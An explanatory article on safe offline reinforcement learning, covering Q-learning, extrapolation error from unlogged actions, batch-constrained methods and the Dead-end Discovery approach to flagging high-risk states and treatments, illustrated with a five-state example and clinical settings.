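# Safe offline reinforcement learning: identifying dead-end states and conservative distributional value estimates

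## Background: learning decisions from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, in which each decision changes the situation for the next. The learning program receives numerical rewards but isn't told which decisions are correct, and it searches for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program must learn from a fixed record of someone else's decisions, such as the charts of an intensive-care unit, and cannot try out decisions of its own.

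In safe offline reinforcement learning, researchers try to learn from a fixed record a way of making decisions that will not lead to disaster when people use it. One source of disaster is the dead end, a situation from which failure follows whatever anyone does next, though nothing may have visibly gone wrong yet. Some researchers try to find dead ends in the record so that people can be warned while they can still avoid them. Others lower the estimates that guide decisions where the record has little data, and estimate the full spread of outcomes because an average can hide a small chance of catastrophe.

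### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment; in a hospital it might include a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as a dose of a drug. After the action, the process moves to a next state and produces a *reward*, a number that is often zero. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The state, action, reward and next state make up a *transition*.

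The Markov assumption is that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Medical records satisfy this assumption poorly. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that these records are partial observations shaped by how clinicians behave, and that a recorded "action" may mean only that a drug was ordered, not that it was given.

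An *episode* is one run of the process. It ends in a *terminal state*, after which there is no more reward. In an intensive-care record, recovery and death can be terminal states. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the episode. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

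$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example of discounting in which γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward quickly. When only the outcome matters and every episode eventually ends, γ = 1 is the more natural choice. With γ = 1, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the expected return equals the probability of success.

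### The Q-function and how a program learns it

Most methods relevant to dead ends use the *Q-function*. For a policy π, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Picking the action with the largest $Q^*$ value in each state is therefore optimal.

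$Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. Terminal states have value zero.

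Solving the equation directly takes the transition probabilities, and usually nobody knows them. *Q-learning* gets by with observed transitions. It starts from arbitrary values and, for each transition (s, a, r, s′), moves one entry of the table a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The step size η sets how far each update moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the *target*, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which depends partly on the table's own current estimates.

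Murphy works through a tiny case: three cells in a column, with an exit at the bottom that pays 1, γ = 0.9, η = 1 and all values at zero to begin with. The first episode that reaches the exit sets the value of "down" in the bottom cell to 1 and leaves everything else at zero. The second sets "down" in the middle cell to 0.9. The third sets it to 0.81 in the top cell. News of the outcome travels backwards, here by one cell per episode. (A mistake in one entry travels back by the same route, which is how a wrong guess about an unrecorded action can spoil decisions well before it.)

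Tabular Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the step size shrinks suitably and every state-action pair comes up infinitely often. The second condition fails for any pair missing from a fixed record.

Tables also run out of room. Two patients almost never have identical measurements, so a table would rarely see the same state twice. The remedy is a neural network $Q_w(s,a)$ with adjustable weights w, and training makes the squared gap between the two sides of the Q-learning update small:

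$$\bigl(\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\,\bigr)^2$$

Training averages this loss over random batches of stored transitions. The barred weights $\bar w$ belong to a *target network*, an older copy of the same network that stays fixed for a while. Without it, every change to w would also shift the target, which can make training unstable. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues combined these elements in their deep Q-network (DQN), which outperformed humans at various Atari games.

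### Learning from somebody else's decisions

In ordinary, *online* reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what happens, updates its policy and acts again with the new one. Q-learning does not strictly need this loop, since its update accepts transitions from any source, including old logs of a system unrelated to machine learning. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest offline method as filling the store of transitions with existing data and collecting nothing new, though they note that not all methods of this kind work well. They define the offline problem as finding, from a static dataset of transitions, the policy with the highest expected return when it is actually run. Older papers call this "batch reinforcement learning".

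The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, is whatever chose the actions in the dataset. It can be an earlier controller or several hundred doctors on different shifts, and often nobody can write it down. In hospitals it also depends on information the dataset leaves out. Zhao notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy the record by predicting the recorded action from the state, which makes sense when an expert made the decisions. Offline reinforcement learning can start from a record of mixed quality and search for a policy that does better than the record's average. But a policy can only improve on the record by acting differently, so the learner needs to know what would have happened if, for example, a patient had been given a different drug. An online learner can try the other drug and observe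 the result, but an offline learner has to estimate it.

The harm from losing the chance to check decisions is hard to state in general, but a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, restated by Levine and colleagues, gives an idea of it. Suppose a program trains on states from a log, with the *correct* action supplied for each, and errs with probability ε on states of that kind. Over an episode of T steps, the best available upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as εT². If the program can instead run its own policy and then receive correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. They differ because a single mistake can put the policy in a state unlike any in the log, where the error rate ε no longer holds and further mistakes follow. Learning from a real log is harder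 still, because it records the actions people took without marking which were correct.

In most clinical settings, a program can't learn by exploring, because legal and ethical constraints rule out trying alternative courses of treatment, as *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) observes. Levine and colleagues consider even a fully trained policy a difficult prospect for clinicians, and a partially trained one out of the question. For the same reasons, *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy for ventilator settings on past records alone.

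Industry has milder versions of the problem. Collecting data is expensive with robots and dangerous with self-driving cars. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a motor that may be permanently damaged if it exceeds its torque limit even once. A simulator helps where the physics is well understood, but much less in online education or customer service. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains, people are part of the environment in those settings, and nobody has an accurate simulator of people. An online learner also makes its worst decisions early, when it knows least, and real users would bear the consequences.

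Logs of normal operation cost little by comparison, and collecting them doesn't change how the system runs. But they are biased, because competent staff avoid actions they believe to be disastrous. A log may therefore contain very few examples of the actions a safe policy most needs to avoid.

### What "safe" can mean

A common way to formalise safety is to limit average cost. Each step carries a *cost* as well as a reward, such as a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden area, and the task is to maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. Kushwaha and colleagues present this *constrained Markov decision process* as the field's standard formulation. It is convenient to optimise and is enough for some purposes. A factory, for example, may care only about average wear on a machine.

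Expected cost can be the wrong measure for rare catastrophes. If 99 of 100 runs have zero cost and one has a cost of 50, the average is 0.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of 1. *SteinGate* (2026) makes this objection to expected-cost limits. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit but notes that it guarantees nothing about any single run.

A stricter notion of safety limits the bad tail of the outcome distribution. One way is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the example, the worst one per cent of runs has an average cost of 50, which makes the problem clear. Another way is to limit the probability that anything goes wrong at all. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the requirement that the system stay inside a safe set of states for the whole run with at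 least a chosen probability.

A policy can also be required never to enter a state from which it cannot recover. This differs from requiring that nothing bad happen at the current step. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall passes a rule that checks only for collisions, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The rule would have had to apply several seconds earlier. Attaching a large penalty to failure may not be enough either. Zhao warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other gains.

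### A small example

A five-state example lets us check each method against the truth. An episode starts in state S and ends in one of two terminal states, success or failure. S has two actions, "around" and "through". "Around" leads straight to success with probability 0.9 or failure with probability 0.1. "Through" leads to a junction, H, which has three actions, a1, a2 and a3. Each of these can lead to D, a dead end.

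| State | Action | What happens next | Lowest possible probability of eventual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | around | success 0.9, failure 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S | through | H, always | 0.05 |
| H | a1 | success 0.95, D 0.05 | 0.05 |
| H | a2 | success 0.6, D 0.4 | 0.40 |
| H | a3 | D, always | 1.00 |
| D | any | D again 0.8, failure 0.2 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes the best available choices after the action in question. In D the choice makes no difference, because each step leads to failure with probability 0.2 whichever action the policy takes. The chance of still being in D after n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which approaches zero, so every episode that enters D eventually fails. Failure takes five steps on average, and about a third of these episodes are still going after five steps. In the Life-Gate toy problem of Fatemi and colleagues, an agent in a dead-end region may likewise go on choosing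 actions for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate".

The best plan is "through" followed by a1, which fails in 5 per cent of episodes, half as often as "around". This advantage depends entirely on the choice at H, because "through" followed by a2 fails four times as often as "around". Never entering D is also a different notion of safety from failing as rarely as possible, since a policy that must avoid D has to go around and then fails twice as often as the best plan. A sensible rule therefore has to count direct failure as well as dead ends.

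The record that the learner receives includes a1 and a2 at H. It contains no instance of a3.

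## How value errors about unlogged actions lead into dead ends

In the five-state example, the dataset contains a1 and a2 at the junction H but no instance of a3, which leads straight to the dead end D. Q-learning still has to estimate a value for a3, because its target takes a maximum over every action available in the next state, including those never taken in the data. Researchers call an action *out-of-distribution* in a state when it rarely or never appears there in the dataset. A single wrong value for such an action can send a policy into a dead end.

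### Where the number for an unseen action comes from

In a table, the number is whatever the programmer put there at the start, since no transition ever updates the entry for a3 at H. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, make this exact. They prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different decision process. In that process the transition probabilities are the frequencies observed in the data, and every unlogged action ends the episode at once with a reward equal to its starting value. A table that starts at 1 therefore treats a3 as perfectly safe, and a table that starts at 0 treats it as fatal. (Zero happens to be right here, but it would also condemn every harmless action that nobody had tried.)

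A neural network computes all its values from shared weights instead of storing a separate entry for each state and action, so training on other states and actions also changes its value for a3 at H. If a3 is a drug that helps most patients, the network may well assign it a high value at H, where it is lethal. The training loss has no term for a3 at H, so nothing in training corrects this error.

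Fujimoto and colleagues named this mistake *extrapolation error* and identified three causes. The most obvious is missing data. The second is that when an action has random outcomes and appears only a few times, the observed frequencies can be far from the true probabilities. The third is that training weights each transition by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the network may fit poorly in states that a new policy visits often, even if some data exist there.

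### Why the maximum favours overestimates

Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but taking a maximum over the estimates keeps them from cancelling out. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and each estimate is independently off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. The larger of the two is 0.1 too high three times in four, when at least one error is positive, and 0.1 too low otherwise, so on average it is 0.05 too high.

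The same thing happens with any estimates $\hat Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The maximum estimate across actions is never below the estimate for the action with the highest average, so the average of the maximum is at least as high as that action's average.

The size of the bias depends on the number of actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider m actions with equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The largest estimate is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 1/3 for two actions and 9/11 for ten. They also prove a lower bound that does not require independent errors. If the errors in a state sum to zero and their mean square is C, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For errors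 of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, C is 0.02 and the bound is 0.1, which equals the actual overestimate.

Values can be overestimated even without random noise. In another demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's values at sampled states. The samples were exact, but each action lacked a different pair of neighbouring sample points. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial that passed through every sample was less accurate in the gaps, which is a concern for neural networks because people use them for their flexibility.

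These calculations assume that the actions are equally good. If the gap between the best action's value and the others is larger than the errors can close, the maximum still selects the best action and the bias vanishes. At H, a1 succeeds with probability 0.95 and a3 never does, so modest errors would do no damage. But the error for an unlogged action can be large because there are no data to limit it.

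An inflated maximum then spreads to the values of earlier decisions, as any error in a Q-value does. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the errors in practice differ between states, so they spread wrong information about which states are better. If all values rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change and the policy would be no worse.

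Double Q-learning, a well-known remedy for overestimation, trains two Q-functions on different transitions. One picks the action and the other estimates its value, so an action chosen because the first function overestimated it gets a separate estimate. The usual neural-network version, Double DQN, takes the second estimate from the target network, which is only an older copy of the first network. Nagarajan and colleagues found that overestimation persists for this reason. Their own algorithm trains two separate functions, as Double Q-learning does. It reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games, but those agents kept collecting data as they played. Offline, two networks trained on the same record both lack data on a3 at H, and there is little reason to expect their guesses about its value to be independent.

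### Certain failure where 5 per cent was possible

The example shows how much damage one wrong value can do. Here Q-values are probabilities of success (γ = 1). Suppose the record is large enough for the learner to get the value of every logged action right, but the network outputs 1 for a3 at H, which means no risk of failure.

| State | Action | True Q-value | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
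| H | a1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| H | a2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| H | a3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| S | through | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| S | around | 0.90 | 0.90 |

H now looks perfectly safe, and "through" looks better than "around" by 0.10. The learned policy therefore goes through, takes a3, enters D and fails in every episode, while the best plan fails in only 5 per cent. Yet the learned policy is predicted to be the best, with a failure rate of zero.

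"Through" is the better choice at S, so the error only exaggerates its advantage there, and the fatal decision comes one step later. If a1 succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, "around" would be the better choice at S, but the false value of a3 would lead the agent to choose "through", so both decisions would be wrong.

Any estimate for a3 above 0.95 has the same effect as an estimate of 1. At 0.96, the learner picks a3 and predicts a failure rate of 4 per cent, but the actual rate is 100 per cent. At 0.94, it picks a1 and the overestimate does no harm. A small change in one estimate can therefore switch the learner from the best available policy to the worst.

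Patients who received a1 or a2 sometimes ended up in D, so D is in the record, and the learner correctly gives it a value of zero. This also doesn't help the learner evaluate a3, because the record doesn't show that a3 leads to D.

An online learner with the same false estimate would recover quickly. It would try a3, land in D and, with a step size of 0.1, lower the estimate from 1 to 0.9. That is below the value of a1, so the learner would return to a1 after one failed episode. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such optimism can be useful online because it leads the learner to explore unfamiliar states and actions. Offline, the learner never receives the correcting transition, and longer training only propagates the false value more accurately into the value of "through".

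### Unfamiliar states, and no way back

In the training loss, every next state s′ comes from the record, and only the action a′ in the maximum may be new. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when someone runs the learned policy and its actions lead to states outside the record. *Distribution shift* is the mismatch between the states and actions in the record and those the new policy produces.

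A policy can reach unfamiliar states through familiar actions alone. Suppose clinicians chose a certain option at random half the time at each of 20 steps. Each choice is well documented, but only about one episode in a million has that option at all 20 steps. Whether this matters depends on whether different sequences of actions pass through the same states. In an extreme case given by Jiang and Xie, a problem has one state and two actions, so every sequence passes through that state and a moderately large dataset is enough to judge any policy. Dead ends have the opposite effect, because an episode that takes a wrong turn can never rejoin the path it left, and its remaining steps contain no information about what lay further along that path.

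Irreversibility makes both kinds of error worse. In a task where mistakes are reversible, the log contains slips followed by recoveries, so a learner can learn how to recover. No recovery follows a dead end, so the learner has no example to learn from and the policy can't correct its mistake later. If a policy slips at 1 per cent of steps and each slip costs one step's reward, it loses 1 per cent of the total. If each slip is fatal, the policy has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps.

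A fixed record can even make a dead end look escapable. D is a dead end only if no action there can avoid failure, and the record may not contain every action. Suppose D has two actions, the record contains only one, and the network outputs a value of 1 for the other. The logged action leaves the patient in D with probability 0.8, so its learned value becomes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the values of a1 and a2 at H both rise to 1. D now appears to have a guaranteed way out, although every recorded episode that entered it ended in failure. Dead-end values, which the next section defines, share this weakness because they also come from a Bellman equation with a maximum.

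### The experiments of 2018

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how strongly extrapolation error affects ordinary algorithms. They tested Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG trains a second network alongside its Q-network to output the action with the highest estimated value, so in effect it searches for the Q-network's largest overestimates.

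In the most telling test, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same growing store of transitions. One chose the actions, and the other only learned from the results. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. Since the algorithm and the data were the same, the most likely explanation is that only the active agent's mistakes showed up in the data, where training could correct them.

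The offline agent also failed to learn the task from better data, a million transitions from a trained expert. It overestimated the values of actions the expert would not have taken, so it soon learned to take them, and its value estimates diverged. The expert's log, like other logs of competent decisions, contained almost no evidence that other actions were bad. For a third dataset, the experimenters added a lot of random noise to the actions to make the data varied, but the agent still performed much worse than the policy that had collected it.

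These results are old and come from an algorithm with no offline precautions, so they are little guide to how well current methods work. They do show that an algorithm that can in principle learn from anyone's data can still fail badly on a fixed dataset. Adding precautions did not immediately solve the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that algorithms designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform the single behaviour policy that generated their data.

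### Keeping to actions in the record

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed is to stop the maximum from reaching unlogged actions. In a table, with $\mathcal{B}$ for the dataset, the Q-learning target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

At H, the maximum now covers only a1 and a2. It equals 0.95, and the learned policy is the best one. If every action has a single fixed consequence and the data consist of complete episodes, this rule provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy.

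With continuous actions, a policy will almost never repeat a recorded action exactly, so the practical algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), looks for actions similar to the recorded ones. A generative model trained on the record generates several candidate actions that the behaviour policy could plausibly have taken in the current state. Another network adjusts each candidate within a small range, and BCQ picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning with one candidate and no adjustment, and to Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments. It also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages the policy from heading for states where their estimates differ.

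Fujimoto and colleagues rank staying close to logged actions above reaching familiar states. This order makes sense because the learner can't estimate which states an action leads to without data on that action.

BCQ was the only algorithm they tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. In one task, the data were 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and noisily otherwise, and BCQ did much better than this noisy expert. Data like this make the test fairly easy for BCQ. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, complain that promising offline results almost always come from noisy versions of near-optimal policies, which favours methods that exploit this kind of data.

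The guarantee also fails when actions have random consequences, as they do in medicine. Suppose a2 at H succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but the record contains it only three times. With probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, all three patients recovered. The learner then estimates a success rate of 100 per cent for a2, chooses it over a1, and gets a policy that fails 40 per cent of the time. The constraint allows this policy because every action involved is in the record. A strict constraint also rules out unlogged actions that would have been better. Conservative penalties, covered in a later section, lower the values of doubtful actions without forbidding them.

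### How much data an offline learner may need

There are proven limits on how much a better algorithm can help, and the proof by Xiao and colleagues relies on something very like a dead end. For example, a corridor might have ten states with four actions in each. One action leads to the next state, and the other three lead to a trap where the reward is zero forever. The reward at the end of the corridor is either good or bad on average, and the learner has to find out which. Whoever collects the data must fix a policy in advance, without knowing the right actions, so in the worst case the logging policy takes each of them with probability at most 1/4. The probability that an episode gets through all ten states is then at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. An online learner could find the right action in one state before moving on to the next, and would need about 40 episodes to map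 the corridor.

In general, for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps (H here is a number, not the junction), the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best return grows at least as fast as $A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}/\varepsilon^2$. The requirement is still exponential if the log comes from a nearly optimal policy and the aim is to halve that policy's remaining shortfall. Xiao and colleagues also prove that a plain algorithm and a pessimistic one both come close to this limit, and they don't expect pessimism to help much in the worst case. Caution can stop a learner from acting on a wild guess about the corridor, but it can't supply the missing observations. Offline learning remains tractable if either the number of states or the number of steps is small.

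*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves an exponential gap under conditions that are in most ways much easier for the offline learner. An adviser who knows every version of the problem, but not which one is real, chooses the best possible dataset. The learner is given the exact rewards and transition probabilities for each action in that dataset, as if it had infinite data there. It is also given a short list of features and the fact that the optimal Q-values are a linear function of them.

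In Zanette's construction, each action is a d-dimensional vector of length at most 1 with no negative coordinates. One special action offers a safe return of ½. In one version of the problem, actions very close to a secret direction w also give a reward, and choosing w at every step brings a total return of 1. In the other version, those actions give nothing. All remaining actions give nothing in both versions, so a dataset with no action close to w looks the same in either. The learner can only guess whether to take the safe return, and a wrong guess loses at least ½. The region around w is so small that a dataset needs a number of actions exponential in d to cover every place w could be. For γ = 0.99 and d = 21, Zanette's formula gives more than 200 billion actions.

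An online learner needs 22 policies. The transition probabilities depend on w, so the learner can find w's coordinates one at a time by trying 21 well-chosen vectors, then try w itself to find out whether there is a reward. An offline learner could work out w from the same 21 observations, but it couldn't then try w to check for the reward.

This worst-case result shows only that some problems are this hard. It requires an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon and the same exact observations, d well-chosen observations per time step are enough. The result also requires a very large set of actions or states, since in a small table the adviser could include every state and action. Hospital episodes are finite, and clinicians don't choose treatments blindly, so neither bound predicts how many patient records a particular hospital would need.

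## Defining dead ends and the values that reveal them

The data in the five-state example don't label D as a dead end. Each episode records its outcome, but failure may become certain many steps earlier, in a state that looks unremarkable. A learner therefore needs an exact definition of a dead end and a quantity it can estimate from outcomes. Fatemi and colleagues provided both in 2021 with a method they named Dead-end Discovery (DeD), which looks for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment.

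### Dead ends and rescue states

A *dead end* is a non-terminal state that leads to the bad outcome with probability one, whatever actions follow. A *rescue state* is a non-terminal state from which the right actions lead to the good outcome with probability one. In the example, D is a dead end, and there is no rescue state because even the best plan fails in 5 per cent of episodes. If a1 always succeeded, both H and S would be rescue states.

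In a dead end, every action leads to failure or to another dead end, so every sequence of actions eventually fails. A rescue state needs only one action that leads with certainty to success or to another rescue state, so a patient there can still die if a different action is chosen. For example, even if a1 were perfect, a3 at H would lead to D. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, an account of DeD for general readers, notes that most patients are in neither kind of state.

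A single recorded recovery from a state shows that it isn't a dead end, but deaths alone can't show that a state is one, no matter how many are recorded, because an action nobody tried might have saved the patient.

### The security condition

Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that action a in state s leads to a dead end at the next step, and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it leads straight to failure. Fatemi and colleagues require a policy π to satisfy the *security condition* for every λ between 0 and 1:

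$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(s,a)\le 1-\lambda$$

If a treatment leads to a dead end or to immediate death at least 80 per cent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. If the treatment always leads to one of these outcomes, the policy must never choose it.

A policy can meet this condition and still act badly. The best plan at H takes a1 every time, but a1 has a 5 per cent chance of leading to D, so the condition limits the probability of taking a1 to 95 per cent. The policy must then take a2 the other 5 per cent of the time, and the failure rate from H rises from 5 to 6.75 per cent.

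The condition can also be very lax. Suppose a state has one perfectly safe action and four that each lead to a dead end 80 per cent of the time. A policy that picks each of the five with equal probability satisfies the condition but still enters a dead end 64 per cent of the time. In other states, no policy can satisfy the condition. If there are only two actions and each leads to a dead end 70 per cent of the time, the policy may choose each at most 30 per cent of the time, so the probabilities can't add up to one.

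All of this happens because the limit on each action doesn't depend on the alternatives. The condition works better as a warning about particular actions, which is roughly how Fatemi and colleagues want doctors to use it, or as a rule for a policy that should stay partly random.

### From outcomes to values

The condition can't be checked directly, because that would require knowing all the dead ends and the true transition probabilities. Fatemi and colleagues instead use two auxiliary decision problems that keep the original states, actions and transition probabilities and change only the rewards. The first gives a reward of −1 for entering failure, the second gives +1 for entering success, and all other rewards are 0. Both are undiscounted (γ = 1). Their optimal Q-functions are $Q_D^*$, which lies between −1 and 0, and $Q_R^*$, which lies between 0 and 1.

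In the failure problem, the return is −1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is minus the probability of failure. Maximising this return minimises that probability, so $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking action $a$ in state $s$. By the same reasoning, $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the highest achievable probability of success.

With discounting, the value would lose this meaning. If γ = 0.9, the value v of D would satisfy v = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8v, which gives about −0.71, so D would look like a state with a 29 per cent chance of survival. Dead ends that lead to failure more slowly would look even safer. If the chance of failure at each step in D were 2 per cent instead of 20, the value would be about −0.17.

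To connect $Q_D^*$ with the security condition, take the Bellman equation for the failure problem, with $r_D$ for its reward and $V_D^*(s')=\max_{a'}Q_D^*(s',a')$ for the value of a state:

$$Q_D^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r_D(s,a,s')+V_D^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

The sum splits according to the kind of state that comes next.

- A dead end brings no reward yet, but every path from it fails, so $V_D^*(s')=-1$. These states contribute $-P_D(s,a)$.
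- Failure brings a reward of −1 and ends the episode, which contributes $-F_D(s,a)$.
- Success contributes nothing.
- Any other state brings no reward yet, and its value is minus the lowest achievable probability of failing later. Weighted by how likely each such state is, these values add up to a contribution that Fatemi and colleagues write as $-M_D(s,a)$.

Adding the contributions and changing the sign gives, with (s,a) left out for brevity,

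$$-Q_D^*=P_D+F_D+M_D$$

The last term covers the case where the next step avoids both failure and dead ends. It is the probability that the episode fails later even if every later action is the best available. In the running example, the terms are as follows.

| State | Action | $P_D$ | $F_D$ | $M_D$ | $Q_D^*$ | $1+Q_D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | around | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
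| S | through | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| H | a1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| H | a2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| H | a3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | any | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

"Through" carries no immediate danger, since H is neither a failure nor a dead end. All of its risk is in $M_D$, because even a1 sometimes leads to D a step later. A model that predicted only the next step's danger would assign "through" zero risk.

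### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Fatemi and colleagues has six parts, three about failure and three about success. $P_R$ is the probability that the next state is a rescue state, and $F_R$ is the probability that it is success.

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| $Q_D^*=-1$ exactly when $P_D+F_D=1$ | Only actions that lead with certainty to a dead end or failure have the value −1 |
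| $Q_R^*=1$ exactly when $P_R+F_R=1$ | Only actions that lead with certainty to a rescue state or success have the value 1 |
| For some $\delta_D$ between −1 and 0, $Q_D^*\ge\delta_D$ unless $P_D+F_D=1$ | A single threshold separates the certainly fatal actions from all others |
| For some $\delta_R$ between 0 and 1, $Q_R^*\le\delta_R$ unless $P_R+F_R=1$ | A single threshold separates the certainly safe actions from all others |
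| If $\pi\le 1+Q_D^*$, then $P_D+F_D\ge\lambda$ implies $\pi\le 1-\lambda$ | A policy that stays under the cap satisfies the security condition |
| If $\pi\ge Q_R^*$, then $P_R+F_R\ge\lambda$ implies $\pi\ge\lambda$ | A policy that stays above the floor chooses promising actions at least that often |

The cap $1+Q_D^*$ works because $M_D$ is a probability and can't be negative. If $P_D+F_D\ge\lambda$, then

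$$\pi(s,a)\;\le\;1+Q_D^*(s,a)\;=\;1-P_D-F_D-M_D\;\le\;1-P_D-F_D\;\le\;1-\lambda$$

With this inequality, a program can enforce the security condition without choosing λ or listing any dead ends. It needs only $Q_D^*$, which Q-learning can estimate from recorded outcomes. The cap is sometimes stricter than necessary. For example, it limits the probability of choosing "through" to 0.95, although the security condition sets no limit on that action.

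The floor is harder to use because, at S, it would require a policy to choose "through" at least 95 per cent of the time and "around" at least 90 per cent of the time.

The thresholds exist because a finite set of numbers above −1 has a lowest member, and $\delta_D$ can be that number. In the example, the lowest value above −1 is −0.40, so any $\delta_D$ above −1 and up to −0.40 works. But the theorem gives no way to find the threshold in a real problem, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that it could lie very close to −1. $\delta_R$ is also less informative about dead ends than one might expect. It has to be at least 0.95 here, which puts a1, the best action at H, on the same side of the threshold as a3.

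In practice DeD uses lower values of $\delta_R$, and it raises a *flag* when the estimates fall below the chosen thresholds.

### When the values are only estimates

Nobody has $Q_D^*$ itself, so the cap has to use an estimate $Q_D$. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the security condition still holds if the estimate meets three requirements. It must equal −1 for every action in a dead end, it must never be positive, and no entry may be higher than its own one-step update:

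$$Q_D(s,a)\le\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r_D(s,a,s')+\max_{a'}Q_D(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Value estimates for states that are not dead ends can be badly wrong, as long as they are too pessimistic. If the estimates for dead ends reach only −0.8, the guarantee weakens, and the policy may still have up to a 0.2 probability of choosing an action that always leads to a dead end.

A program can enforce the sign by clipping, but the last requirement is harder to meet, and the overestimates described in the previous section violate it. Suppose the network outputs 0 for a3 at H and correctly outputs −1 for D. The one-step update for a3 is then −1, so the output of 0 is too high. The cap for a3 is 1, so the policy may take the fatal action every time. Fatemi and colleagues recognise that overestimation breaks this assumption, but their 2021 experiments used no method designed for offline learning to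 prevent it.

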